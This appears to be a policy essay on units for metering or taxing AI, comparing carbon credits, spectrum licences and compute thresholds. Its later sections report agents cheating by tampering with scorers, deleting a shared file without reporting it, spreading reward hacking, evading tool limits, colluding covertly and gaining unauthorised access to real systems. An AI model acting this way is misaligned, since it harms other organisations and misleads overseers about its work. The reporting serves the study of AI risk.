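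In July 2026, four years after the revision began, the organisation's standards board asked its experts to work on several market-based methods that reflect these different views of what the figure is for. A report can include two or three figures while the argument continues, but a tax bill has to be based on one. If that were the market-based figure, the data centre could also reduce its tax bill to zero by signing a contract, without using any less electricity.

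### Credits for making more of a gas

Charging companies for emissions has worked better than paying them to emit less. Under the UN's Clean Development Mechanism, projects in developing countries earned a credit for each tonne of CO2 equivalent they avoided, and sold the credits to companies and governments with emission limits. Some of the most profitable projects destroyed HFC-23, a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Each tonne of HFC-23 officially counted as 11,700 tonnes of CO2.

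A factory that made a tonne of refrigerant and 30 kilograms of waste HFC-23 could earn 351 credits by burning the HFC-23, worth €3,510 at €10 each. If it ran more cleanly and made only 15 kilograms of HFC-23, it would earn half as much. Michael Wara calculated in *Nature* in 2007 that HFC-23 credits up to 2012 would be worth about €4.7 billion, while capturing and destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million. Manufacturers could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant.

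The UN capped the HFC-23 waste that could earn credits at 3% of refrigerant output and excluded new factories. Lambert Schneider found in 2011 that some plants still made less HFC-23 in periods when they could not earn credits for it. In Russia, under a related scheme, Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found that plants raised their output of waste gases to unprecedented levels once extra waste could earn credits. The EU stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in 2013.

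Forest credits have a different weakness, which is that they depend on a baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without the project. Suppose a developer predicts that loggers will clear 1,000 hectares, and they clear 400. The project earns credits for 600 hectares. If loggers would have cleared only 450 hectares without the project, it saved 50. In a 2023 paper in *Science*, West and colleagues compared forest projects in six countries with similar unprotected land. Of the 89 million credits the projects were expected to produce, the researchers linked only 5.4 million (6%) to real reductions in emissions. Verra, the organisation that certified many of the projects, disputes the study's method.

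A 2024 review by Probst and colleagues covers carbon credits for almost a billion tonnes and estimates that less than 16% represented real emission reductions. The share was 25% for forest protection but 68% for the notorious HFC-23 credits, probably because a factory can weigh the gas it destroys, while nobody can measure how many trees loggers would otherwise have cut down.

A reward for using less AI would need a baseline, although a charge on AI use does not. If a government paid companies 50 cents for every million tokens they saved compared with the previous year, a company could have its agents reread every file ten times this year, then stop and collect the money next year. The replacement share in a levy on lost jobs also depends on a baseline.

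### Grams per token

Carbon accountants have already had to choose a unit for AI. Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification*, an international standard from an industry group, measures emissions as a rate:

(energy × carbon intensity of the electricity + emissions from making the hardware) ÷ functional unit

The functional unit is whatever the software delivers, such as a user served or a file processed. The Green Software Foundation's *SCI for AI Specification Ratified* describes a version for AI that allows, as the functional unit, tokens for language models, inferences for classification models, and FLOP for training efficiency. The specification calls for two scores, one for building and deploying a model and one for using it. The foundation's members approved it in late 2025 and planned to submit it to the International Organization for Standardization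 in 2026, according to the foundation's *Measure AI's Carbon Footprint with Purpose*.

On the example chips, the invoice repair used about 0.031 kWh. At 400 grams per kWh, plus 3 grams for its share of the hardware, it caused about 15 grams of emissions, or 6.8 grams per million tokens. If the agent had needlessly reread another 2 million cached tokens, which take little computing, total emissions would hardly change, but emissions per million tokens would fall to about 3.6 grams.

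A score per repair would stay at about 15 grams. An essay on the Green Software Foundation's website argues for moving from measuring computing towards measuring completed tasks and outcomes. This approach works well for a company comparing two ways of fixing invoices, but a government would then need to decide how many invoice repairs equal one legal brief.

### A risk-weighted token

The same two-step method could produce a unit for AI risk. A regulator would multiply tokens, or chip-hours where no trustworthy token count exists, by one factor for the model's capability and another for its permissions, meaning what the software lets it do. The factors below are invented, and the charge is 10 cents per million weighted tokens:

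| Use | Tokens | Capability | Permissions | Weighted tokens | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model answers staff questions about holidays | 20 million | 0.1 | 1 | 2 million | $0.20 |
| Agent repairs the invoice program | 2.22 million | 1 | 5 | 11.1 million | $1.11 |
| Top model pays suppliers without approval | 2.22 million | 5 | 20 | 222 million | $22.20 |

The holiday chatbot uses nine times as many tokens as the payment agent but pays less than a hundredth as much.

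Public testing bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could measure capability. They shouldn't decide alone how much more a capable model counts, because that is a policy choice, like whether to count methane's warming over 20 or 100 years. A legislature ought to make that choice openly. Deployers would have to declare a model's permissions, since a provider may not know whether its model can reach a bank account. The declaration could go in an approved monitoring plan, with strict checks for large users and a standard form for small ones. A model would get the highest capability factor until somebody tested it.

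Companies would soon look for combinations of models and permissions that lower the weighted total. Suppose the top model plans the payments but has no permission to make them, and passes its instructions to a small model that does. The planning takes 2.2 million tokens, with a factor of 5 for the model and 1 for its permissions. The payments take 20,000 tokens, with factors of 0.1 and 20. The weighted total drops from 222 million to about 11 million, although the top model still determines who gets paid. To prevent this, the rule would have to apply the highest factor of each kind to the whole job.

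Banking regulators have faced a similar problem. Under international rules, banks had to fund part of each asset with their own capital, and the share depended on an official risk weight. Before the 2008 financial crisis, $100 of ordinary mortgages typically required $4 of capital, while $100 of top-rated securities made from mortgages required $1.60. This gave banks a strong reason to turn mortgages into securities, some of which proved far riskier than their weight implied. Whoever sets AI factors should expect companies to favour uses whose factors are too low.

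### Where a token differs from a tonne

CO2 mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne emitted in Richmond does the same harm as a tonne emitted in Rotterdam. But a token's harm depends on how it is used, and weighting tokens wouldn't change that. For example, the invoice agent's weighted count would still be 11.1 million if someone used the agent for a break-in.

The factors would also be much less certain than those used for carbon. A laboratory can burn a sample of fuel and measure the carbon. Even methane's 100-year weight, which scientists have studied for decades, is 27.9 plus or minus 11, according to Collins and Frame. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how much more harm a token does when an agent can spend money, and the risk differs between models in ways that no single capability score captures.

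Adding up weighted tokens is also a problem. Every extra tonne of CO2 contributes to warming, so a country can sensibly limit its total. But a billion harmless answers about holidays don't add up to a disaster, while one successful attack on a power grid might need only a few million tokens. A regulator could still use weighted tokens to share out the cost of supervision, where an approximate split is acceptable. It shouldn't let companies trade them like carbon allowances, because a company that closes its holiday chatbot does nothing to offset the risk from another company's payment agent.

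## How spectrum licences charge for capacity

A government that doesn't trust any count of AI use, weighted or not, could charge for the ability to run AI instead. Mobile phone companies have paid this way for decades. A mobile operator usually buys the right to use spectrum (a band of radio frequencies) in an area for a number of years. It pays the same however many calls its masts carry, even if they carry none. This is a capacity charge, unlike a charge on minutes, gigabytes or sales, which is a use charge.

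### Ninety-four cents per megahertz per person

A wider band can carry more data, and a more populous area has more customers. Analysts therefore compare spectrum prices by dividing each price by the width of the band, in megahertz (MHz), and by the population of the area.

In the US auction of the C-band, which ended in early 2021, bidders offered a total of $80,916,832,754, according to Next TV's *FCC's C-Band Auction Ends on $80,916,832,754 High Note*. CCS Insight's *Big Spenders Seize Game-Changing Spectrum* describes what they were buying: 280 MHz, in blocks of 20 MHz, across 406 areas. That makes 14 blocks in each area and 5,684 licences, all of which sold. The price was:

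$80.92 billion ÷ 280 MHz ÷ 307 million people = $0.94 per MHz per person

At that rate, one block in an area with a million people would cost $18.8 million. *C-band spectrum auctions in the USA* (Wood, 2021) gives 92 cents for the same auction, which implies a population of about 314 million. Even this simple unit depends on which population figures an analyst uses.

The rate also varies with what the licence allows. A 2020 auction of nearby frequencies, known as CBRS, fetched only 22 cents. Holders of those licences must transmit at low power and give way to US Navy radar.

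### What the next-best user would pay

British operators pay annual fees for spectrum that was never auctioned or whose original licence has expired. The regulator, Ofcom, sets the fee to match the spectrum's opportunity cost, which is its value to the next-best user. This method, called administered incentive pricing, dates from a 1998 law, according to a UK government impact assessment.

Suppose a band is worth £4 million a year to a taxi radio company, and £7 million and £10 million a year to two mobile operators. If the regulator charges £7 million a year, the taxi company gives up the band and the operator that values it most can take it. If the regulator misjudges and charges £11 million, nobody uses the band.

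Ofcom can't observe these values, so it estimates a lump sum from auctions in the UK and abroad and spreads it over 20 years. At an illustrative interest rate of 3%, a band worth £100 million would cost £6.7 million a year, before any adjustment for inflation.

There is little evidence that these fees have moved spectrum to better uses. The Ministry of Defence, which pays fees for much of its spectrum, gave up frequencies that Ofcom auctioned to mobile operators for about £1.4 billion in 2018. But ministers had also set a target for releasing public spectrum, so it is hard to say how much the fees contributed. Among mobile operators, spectrum has mostly changed hands through auctions and mergers. Vodafone and Three, for example, agreed to sell 78.8 MHz to O2's owner for £343 million as part of their merger. The fees may have had little effect, or the operators that valued the spectrum most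 may already have had it. Trading also gives operators some of the same incentive as a fee, since an operator that keeps a band it could sell gives up the sale price.

Ofcom has also had trouble keeping the fees at the right level. They came to about £320 million a year until July 2025, when Ofcom cut them by about £60 million, according to ISPreview's *Ofcom Cuts UK Mobile Licence Fees for 900MHz and 1800MHz by GBP60m* (2025). The old total was about 23% higher than the new one. Frontier Economics' *Ofcom cuts the cost of spectrum for mobile phones* attributes the cut to growing evidence that the old fees no longer matched market value. Frontier advised Vodafone, which wanted lower fees, but Ofcom's decision supports Frontier's explanation.

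### Why regulators make operators build

A high price doesn't guarantee that an operator will use its spectrum. An operator that has paid $18.8 million for a block pays nothing more to leave it idle, and saves the expense of masts. It may also hope to sell the block at a profit or want to keep it from a rival. An annual fee discourages this but doesn't always prevent it. Suppose the fee for a band is £7 million, the most a rival would pay each year to use it. If the rival's use would take £9 million of the holder's profits, the holder will pay the fee and leave the band empty.

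Regulators therefore add build-out duties, which require the holder to serve a set share of people or places by a deadline. Mobile operators with C-band licences must cover at least 45% of the population in each area within eight years and 80% within twelve. In 2025 the head of the US regulator questioned whether EchoStar, the owner of Dish, was making enough use of its spectrum. EchoStar said it had met its deadlines, but within months it agreed to sell large parts of its holdings to AT&T and SpaceX for about $40 billion.

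The penalty has to be large enough to matter to the operator. In July 2026 India's telecoms department demanded 268 million rupees from Vodafone Idea for allegedly missing its build-out duties, according to The Pioneer's *Vodafone Idea gets Rs 26.8 crore DoT notice for default* (2026). That is about 0.06% of the company's annual revenue, and probably much less than a serious network expansion would cost.

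### India's 20-year argument about revenue

India charged fixed annual licence fees when it opened its telecoms market to private companies in 1994. The fees were very high, and operators kept failing to pay them. In 1999 the government let operators switch to paying a share of revenue, provisionally 15%, which later fell to 13% and then 8%. The Supreme Court of India's *Union of India v. Association of Unified Telecom Service Providers of India* (2019) recounts this history. The fixed fee failed first, because operators owed it before they had enough customers to pay it, although the history is usually treated as a warning about revenue charges.

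The new charge applied to "adjusted gross revenue". Under the licence, this included call charges, handset sales, interest, dividends and "any other miscellaneous revenue", with no deduction for related costs. Operators could subtract sales taxes and certain payments passed on to other operators, such as charges for connecting calls.

The telecoms regulator had recommended counting only revenue from the licensed service and leaving out handset sales, according to TRAI (2014). In March 2001 an operators' association asked for an exhaustive list of what counted, warning that a list of examples was "bound to give rise to unnecessary disputes". The government kept its wording, and the operators accepted the licences anyway.

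Suppose an operator takes 800 rupees for calls, 100 for handsets and 100 in interest and dividends, and passes 150 on to other operators:

| Rule | Revenue counted | Fee at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed service only, as the operators wanted | 650 rupees | 52 rupees |
| Everything in the licence | 850 rupees | 68 rupees |
| Since October 2021, without interest and dividends | 750 rupees | 60 rupees |

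If the operator bought the handsets for 95 rupees, it made 5 rupees on them and owed a fee of 8.

The operators went to a specialist tribunal in 2003, which sided with them on the main point in 2006. In 2007 it decided which receipts counted, excluding dividends, for example, but including interest on customers' deposits. The Supreme Court upheld the government's definition in 2011, but the parties kept arguing about what it covered. In 2015 the tribunal again ruled largely for the operators, who complained that the definition was far too wide. The Department of Telecommunications' *Revenue Sharing with Telecom Operators* (2019) explains that the operators meanwhile paid according to their own reading, and that court orders often stopped the government from collecting the rest.

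In October 2019 the Supreme Court ruled for the government. It found that the operators had never had a genuine dispute, upheld interest and a penalty of 50% of the shortfall, and gave them three months to pay. The ruling allowed the government to recover more than 926 billion rupees, according to Invest India. Only about a quarter of that was unpaid fees. The rest was interest, penalties and interest on the penalties, all charged because the operators had not paid the fees on time.

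The total reached 1.69 trillion rupees, about $24 billion at the time, once the department added spectrum charges and the results of audits. Its list, reproduced in a Supreme Court of India judgment of 2020, also gives the operators' own calculations. The final column below comes from IANS's *AGR dues of telcos stand at Rs 1.41 lakh crore* (2026) and includes some dues from later years:

| Billion rupees | Demand, October 2019 | Operator's own figure | Still owed, March 2026 |
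|---|---|---|---|
| Vodafone Idea | 583 | 215 | 661 |
| Bharti (Airtel) | 440 | 130 | 412 |
| Tata | 168 | 22 | 166 |
| Reliance Jio | 0.7 | 1.9 | 20 |

Even after the ruling, the largest operators calculated that they owed far less than the government claimed. Companies that were already insolvent, including Aircel and Reliance Communications, accounted for another 390 billion rupees of the demand.

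The government then spent years easing the burden on operators. It proposed letting them pay over 20 years, and the court allowed ten. In September 2021 the cabinet removed non-telecom revenue from the definition, but not retroactively, and offered operators a payment pause of up to four years. The state also converted more than 520 billion rupees of Vodafone Idea's debts into shares and now owns about 49% of the company.

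In April 2026 a government committee reassessed Vodafone Idea's older dues and cut them from 877 billion rupees to 640 billion. Vodafone Idea (2026) reports that it must pay at least 1 billion a year from 2032 to 2035 and 106 billion a year from 2036 to 2041. Because most of the money is not due until 2036 or later, the company values the debt at 249 billion today. Outlook Business' *After 27% AGR Cut, Here's What Vodafone Idea Still Needs to Pay* suggests that Bharti Airtel may ask for similar relief.

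Industry groups still had questions about the new definition in 2023. The Department of Telecommunications answered 26, most of them about what counts as revenue. When one group asked what "activities other than telecom" meant, the department replied in *Representations on review of Definition of Gross Revenue (GR)* (2023) that it couldn't list them because they differ between companies. It confirmed that handset sales and notional income, such as free airtime, still count. But it also reported no major objections to its first assessments under the new rules, so the narrower definition seems to have helped.

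An AI levy on revenue would raise the same questions. If a laboratory raises $10 billion from investors and earns 4% interest on it, a definition like India's would add $400 million to its revenue, and a 3% levy would charge it $12 million on income that didn't come from selling AI. If the laboratory gives developers $100 million of free credits, the tax office would have to decide whether to treat them like free airtime.

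An exhaustive list would prevent much of this arguing, although companies could still relabel their AI to stay off it. It is probably still better to write the list, update it every year with changes that apply only to future sales, and give companies binding answers about doubtful receipts before their first bill. A company that disputes a bill could pay the contested part into a separate account, so that neither side would face 16 years of accumulated interest when a court decided.

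Capacity charges can also end up in court. In June 2026 the Bombay High Court struck down a one-time charge that the Indian government had imposed retrospectively on operators with spectrum above set limits. Business Today's *BT EXPLAINER* (2026) puts the relief at more than 240 billion rupees. Thyagarajan's *Supreme Court seeks Airtel, Vodafone Idea response on Centre's plea* reports that the government has appealed. The megahertz were easy to count, but the operators objected to a new price for spectrum they already held.

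### A licence for computing capacity

The equivalent for AI would be a licence to own or run computing hardware above a set capacity, measured by the chips' rated speed. President Biden's reporting rule for large clusters used such a threshold, set at about 100,000 of the example chips.

A company knows before it orders chips whether it will need a licence, but it can't be nearly as sure how many tokens its customers will use. Large capacity is also hard to hide. If each chip draws one kilowatt, 100,000 chips draw 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 American homes, so the owner needs a large grid connection or its own power station. The licensing office wouldn't need any record of what people asked a chatbot, which would meet Palmer Luckey's objection to token taxes.

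The drawback is that idle chips cost as much as busy ones. Take two data centres with 10,000 chips each, which rent for $2 an hour. One is busy 70% of the time and the other 10%:

| | Busy 70% of the time | Busy 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity fee of $500 per chip per year | $5 million | $5 million |
| The same fee per hour of use | 8 cents | 57 cents |
| 3% charge on rental revenue | $3.7 million | $0.5 million |

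The capacity fee adds 4% to the cost of an hour in the busy data centre and 29% in the quiet one. The owner of the quiet one may be wasteful, or it may be a hospital group that keeps spare machines for emergencies, or a new company still looking for customers. India's first operators were in much the same position as the new company.

The rule would have to apply to the total number of chips in a corporate group, and specify whether the owner or the tenant pays the charge on rented ones. As chips get faster, a fixed threshold would apply to clusters with fewer and fewer chips unless officials raised it.

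### Chips don't interfere with one another

The usual reason for charging for spectrum is that operators transmitting on the same frequency in the same place interfere with each other's signals. A regulator therefore has to choose one operator and exclude the rest, and the price helps it choose. AI chips don't conflict in this way. A chip in Ohio doesn't slow down one in Virginia, and both can run at once.

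The supply of radio spectrum is fixed, although better equipment can fit more data into it. A fee that bidders know about in advance therefore mostly lowers what they offer at auction, and the same band remains in use. Chips can also be scarce, but high prices encourage manufacturers to build more factories. A fee on chips makes computing more expensive, so companies buy less of it.

Incentive pricing would be even less useful for AI chips. The owner of an idle chip already gives up $2 an hour in rent, so the market provides the incentive that Ofcom's fee is meant to create. A duty to use the chips would also make little sense, particularly for a government worried about how much AI is running.

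The government also owns the right to use spectrum, or at least controls it for the public. In the 2020 case, India's government argued that spectrum is a scarce natural resource that belongs to the people, with the state as its trustee. That argument would be hard to apply to chips that a company designed, made and sold.

The closest parallel to radio interference is competition for capacity on the local electricity grid. If one data centre reserves 100 megawatts at a substation, another may have to wait years for a connection. That is a good reason to charge for reserved capacity, but the charge should be per megawatt at that substation and apply equally to other users, such as a steelworks.

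A compute licence therefore needs a different justification, and the fee depends on which one the government chooses. If the fee pays for supervision, it can be tiny. An agency with an annual budget of $10 million could charge $2 a year for each of 5 million licensed chips. If the fee is meant to cover the danger that large clusters pose to other people, officials have to estimate that danger without help from auction prices.

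Spectrum-style auctions would make sense if a government decided to cap the total amount of computing. The cap would make permits scarce, and an auction would give them to the companies willing to pay the most. But the auction would only show what companies would pay for permits under that cap, and the government would still have to decide where to set the cap. Companies might also buy permits just to keep them from rivals, as some operators do with spectrum.

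## How closely each unit follows safety risk

A cap on computing makes sense only if more computing means more danger. For some risks it roughly does. For others, neither computing nor any other unit is much of a guide, as a simple formula shows:

expected harm = number of uses × chance of harm per use × damage each time

A metering unit mostly follows the number of uses. Suppose a chatbot gives a billion answers a year and one in 100,000 costs somebody $50. The harm is $500,000 a year, and it doubles if use doubles. Harm from errors, fraud and spam grows with use in roughly this way.

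Other risks depend much less on volume. Whether a model can help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack depends on its capability, and one conversation may be enough to provide that help. Whether an agent takes harmful actions that nobody authorised depends on its autonomy and permissions. A hospital that can't function without an AI service is in danger if the service fails, especially if only one company could supply it.

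| Unit | Errors, fraud and spam | Help with weapons or cyberattacks | Unauthorised actions | Dependence and concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Weak: one video clip can take more computing than thousands of scam emails | Fair for training, since larger runs tend to produce more capable models; weak for use | Weak: a small model can have access to a bank account | Fair: shows who runs the machines, but not who relies on them |
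| Tokens | Good for a single model, weak between models with different error rates | Weak: a dangerous answer can be short | Weak: reading a file can take more tokens than deleting it | Fair: shows how much customers use, but not whether they could switch |
| Agent-hours | Fair: a faster agent can make more mistakes per hour | Weak: a more capable model often needs less time | Fair: shows how long agents act alone, but not what they may do | Fair: shows reliance on agents, but misses other AI |
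| Revenue | Weak: scammers can use free or self-hosted models | Weak: a laboratory can build a dangerous model before it sells anything | Weak: a company's own agents may earn nothing | Good for market power, but misses free services |
| Human work replaced | Fair: covers mistakes in work that people used to do, but not extra spam | Weak: the danger is often something nobody was paid to do | Weak: two agents can replace the same clerk with very different permissions | Good: shows how many people a firm would need if the AI stopped |

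The choice of unit can also change which company a country appears to depend on most. Suppose one provider handles 80% of a country's tokens at $1 per million, and another handles 20% at $16. The cheaper provider has only 20% of the revenue, but its failure would interrupt four times as much use as the other's. The harm depends on whether customers have a fallback. A firm can manage without AI for a week if its clerks use it to work faster, but probably not if AI has replaced them.

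### Training compute as a first filter

Training compute is arguably the best predictor of dangerous capability. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use it as an initial filter. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, developers can estimate the total before training starts, and small firms can't afford to reach the threshold. Regulators would then examine models above the threshold more closely, so crossing it doesn't have to prove that a model is dangerous. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), lawmakers rely on training compute despite the criticism mainly because it is easy to use.

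*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds no consensus among researchers on compute thresholds. Some side with Heim and Koessler, while Sara Hooker argues that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that governments should avoid these thresholds. Others would accept compute only alongside measures tied more directly to the danger.

Supporters of thresholds also disagree about where the danger begins. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which specify thresholds. The strictest would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and the loosest above 10²⁷. With every chip in use, the example data centre would reach the lower limit in three days and the higher one in eight years.

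Any fixed threshold becomes outdated as companies buy more chips and more models cross it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10²⁶. A regulator with limited staff would want to raise the threshold.

But training also becomes more efficient, which is a reason to lower the threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists better data, optimisation and model design as ways to increase capability without more compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given skill at predicting text had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a 10²⁵ FLOP model two years later with an eighth of the compute. The example data centre would need less than four days instead of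 29.

Some researchers therefore prefer "effective compute", which adjusts FLOP for these efficiency gains. It should follow capability more closely, but it is harder to audit. Officials can estimate raw FLOP from chip logs, but the adjustment depends on experiments that the developer is usually best placed to run.

According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a training threshold works only if advanced models require large clusters that governments can monitor and models below the threshold remain safe. Efficiency gains undermine the second condition, and distributed training, which spreads one training run across many smaller clusters, could undermine the first. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or having internet providers look for suspicious data transfers, but a competent developer might still evade these measures.

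### More ability from longer computing

Training thresholds date from a time when developers improved models mainly by enlarging pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now get much of a model's ability from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards good results, and from letting the finished model compute for longer before it answers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) noted this shift just as several governments were preparing laws based on the older approach.

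*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains that a threshold on training compute could fail because a model below it might match models above it if the user gives it enough compute at inference. At the time, most techniques for using extra inference compute stopped helping beyond some point, so a model at the level of GPT-4 probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times its usual amount. But laboratories were quickly finding ways to use more.

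Progress since then fits that warning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index, which combines many tests, began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. At roughly the same time, developers began releasing models that reason at length and using more reinforcement learning. The timing doesn't prove that these changes caused the speedup, but it suggests that pretraining compute alone is a worse guide to capability than it used to be.

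OpenAI's agents wrote 130 billion tokens for the Navier–Stokes proof. On the example model, writing that much takes 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, about 0.26% of the EU's training threshold. OpenAI's model may have been much larger, and the agents also used compute to read. Still, a group of agents could do something remarkable while adding little to a compute total designed to measure training.

Adding inference to the legal total wouldn't help much. A popular model would have a huge count even if customers only asked it for recipes, while someone who stole it and used it for one long cyberattack would add very little. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that training thresholds remain useful for picking out potentially capable models, but don't govern what happens after training.

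### Equal use, unequal risk

Two agents can do the same amount of work and pose very different risks. The security company Gray Swan tests how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the range in December 2026:

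| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

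At these rates, a thousand such jobs would involve about eight cases of cheating with GPT-6.2 Astra and 628 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. If each job used as many tokens as the invoice repair, a charge of 50 cents per million tokens would total $1,110 for the thousand jobs with either model.

The tests give agents opportunities to cheat, so they don't show how often agents cheat in an ordinary office. The figures are also imprecise. Opus 5.5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, which makes the order of the best models uncertain but hardly affects the gap between the best and the worst. Tests can also undercount cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an AI monitor to look for cheating in its cyber tests, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

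How models rank on safety depends on the hazard. Google's newest Gemini models, for example, were among the best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. A regulator could multiply each model's tokens by its cheating rate, much as a risk-weighted token would use a factor for capability, but a single safety factor for each model would have to ignore or average the differences between hazards.

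Agents can also make one another more dangerous. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. After seeing a teammate cheat and have the work accepted, 94% of agents cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of agents who saw it still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

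Agents could cheat on these tasks, so the percentages may not apply to other work. But the spread between neighbours is a problem for using agent-hours to measure risk. Two firms that each run 256 agents for an hour would both declare 256 agent-hours, even if one kept its agents apart and the other let them all read one another's work.

### Use that nobody pays for

Some of the best-documented incidents of 2026 happened inside AI companies or during tests, where there was no customer to send an invoice to. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web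 pages. (A token in this sense is an access code.)

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the United States. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considers these cases much less serious than earlier security incidents. A levy on revenue would have covered none of this activity. A count of tokens or agent-hours could have included it only if the law applied to a company's internal use.

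A larger count of AI use wouldn't necessarily have helped anyone find the danger in some recent incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) described four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, or records of what its models did, and found no other cases of similar severity, a rate of about one in 120 million. All four came from security tests built by the same outside partner, which had mistakenly connected Claude to the open internet while telling it that it was in a simulation.

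The rate was far higher in a small set of tests by AISI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI had asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the models and the definition of an incident differed and most of the 481 million transcripts were unrelated to hacking. Even so, a regulator that prioritised the largest volumes of use would have examined these 43 runs last.

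*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a similar problem at OpenAI in July, when the company's internal agents communicated and collaborated covertly and then attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

### The dispute over perplexity

If compute is becoming a less reliable guide to capability, regulators could try to measure capability more directly. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes using perplexity, a measure that AI companies already use in research. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to use it as a basis for shared safety standards.

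Perplexity measures how well a pretrained model predicts text. Researchers show the model a passage it has not seen and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. They average the negative logarithms of those probabilities to get the loss, and perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's unpublished code, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). That is a perplexity of 2.7, as if the model were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. Models began to solve open problems in mathematics when the loss reached about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories agree on limits and not cross one until they could monitor their models well enough. Chief executive Sam Altman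 and president Greg Brockman backed agreed limits in an essay on 30 November, but they named no outside body to verify them.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the proposal and publishes Anthropic's loss figures, but objects that loss misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which he warns "may be a more dangerous path".

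The best evidence for his first objection comes from two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. Both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on the capability index that Kaplan uses. The difference arose after pretraining, when a limit on loss would not have applied. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's figures hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though the newer model was far more capable.

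In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open-weight models overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the leading models gained 10 points a year without a limit, models held at a fixed perplexity would still gain about five. Ivanov isn't sure that this applies to closed models, whose developers might put even more effort into later training if a limit blocked other ways to improve.

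A laboratory could game the measure by changing its tokenizer. Suppose a model's losses on a test file add up to 760. If the tokenizer cuts the file into 1,000 tokens, the average loss is 0.76. If a new tokenizer cuts it into 800 larger tokens and the model predicts the whole file equally well, the average rises to 0.95, which makes the model appear only slightly better than GPT-3.5 and further from the limit. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would prevent this. But each laboratory also tests its models on its own private code, so it could choose code that is harder to predict, and outsiders can't compare the laboratories' scores.

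Perplexity still has an advantage over FLOP because it improves when training becomes more efficient. A METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz considers it much better than compute alone for this reason. An agreed test file, held by an outside body, would make perplexity scores comparable, but they would still not capture the effects of reinforcement learning. Testing what finished models can do would cover both stages of training, but Kinniment and colleagues report that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

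Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes monitoring the laboratories as well as the models, by tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee agents and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data. This access would help with incidents that revenue does not reflect, because evaluators could see agents that no customer has used.

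### Counting users

European law also uses the number of users as a sign of risk. Under the Digital Services Act, an online platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, can face the strictest rules. It must then assess the risks it poses to society and pay for an independent audit. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly EU users in the six months to September 2025.

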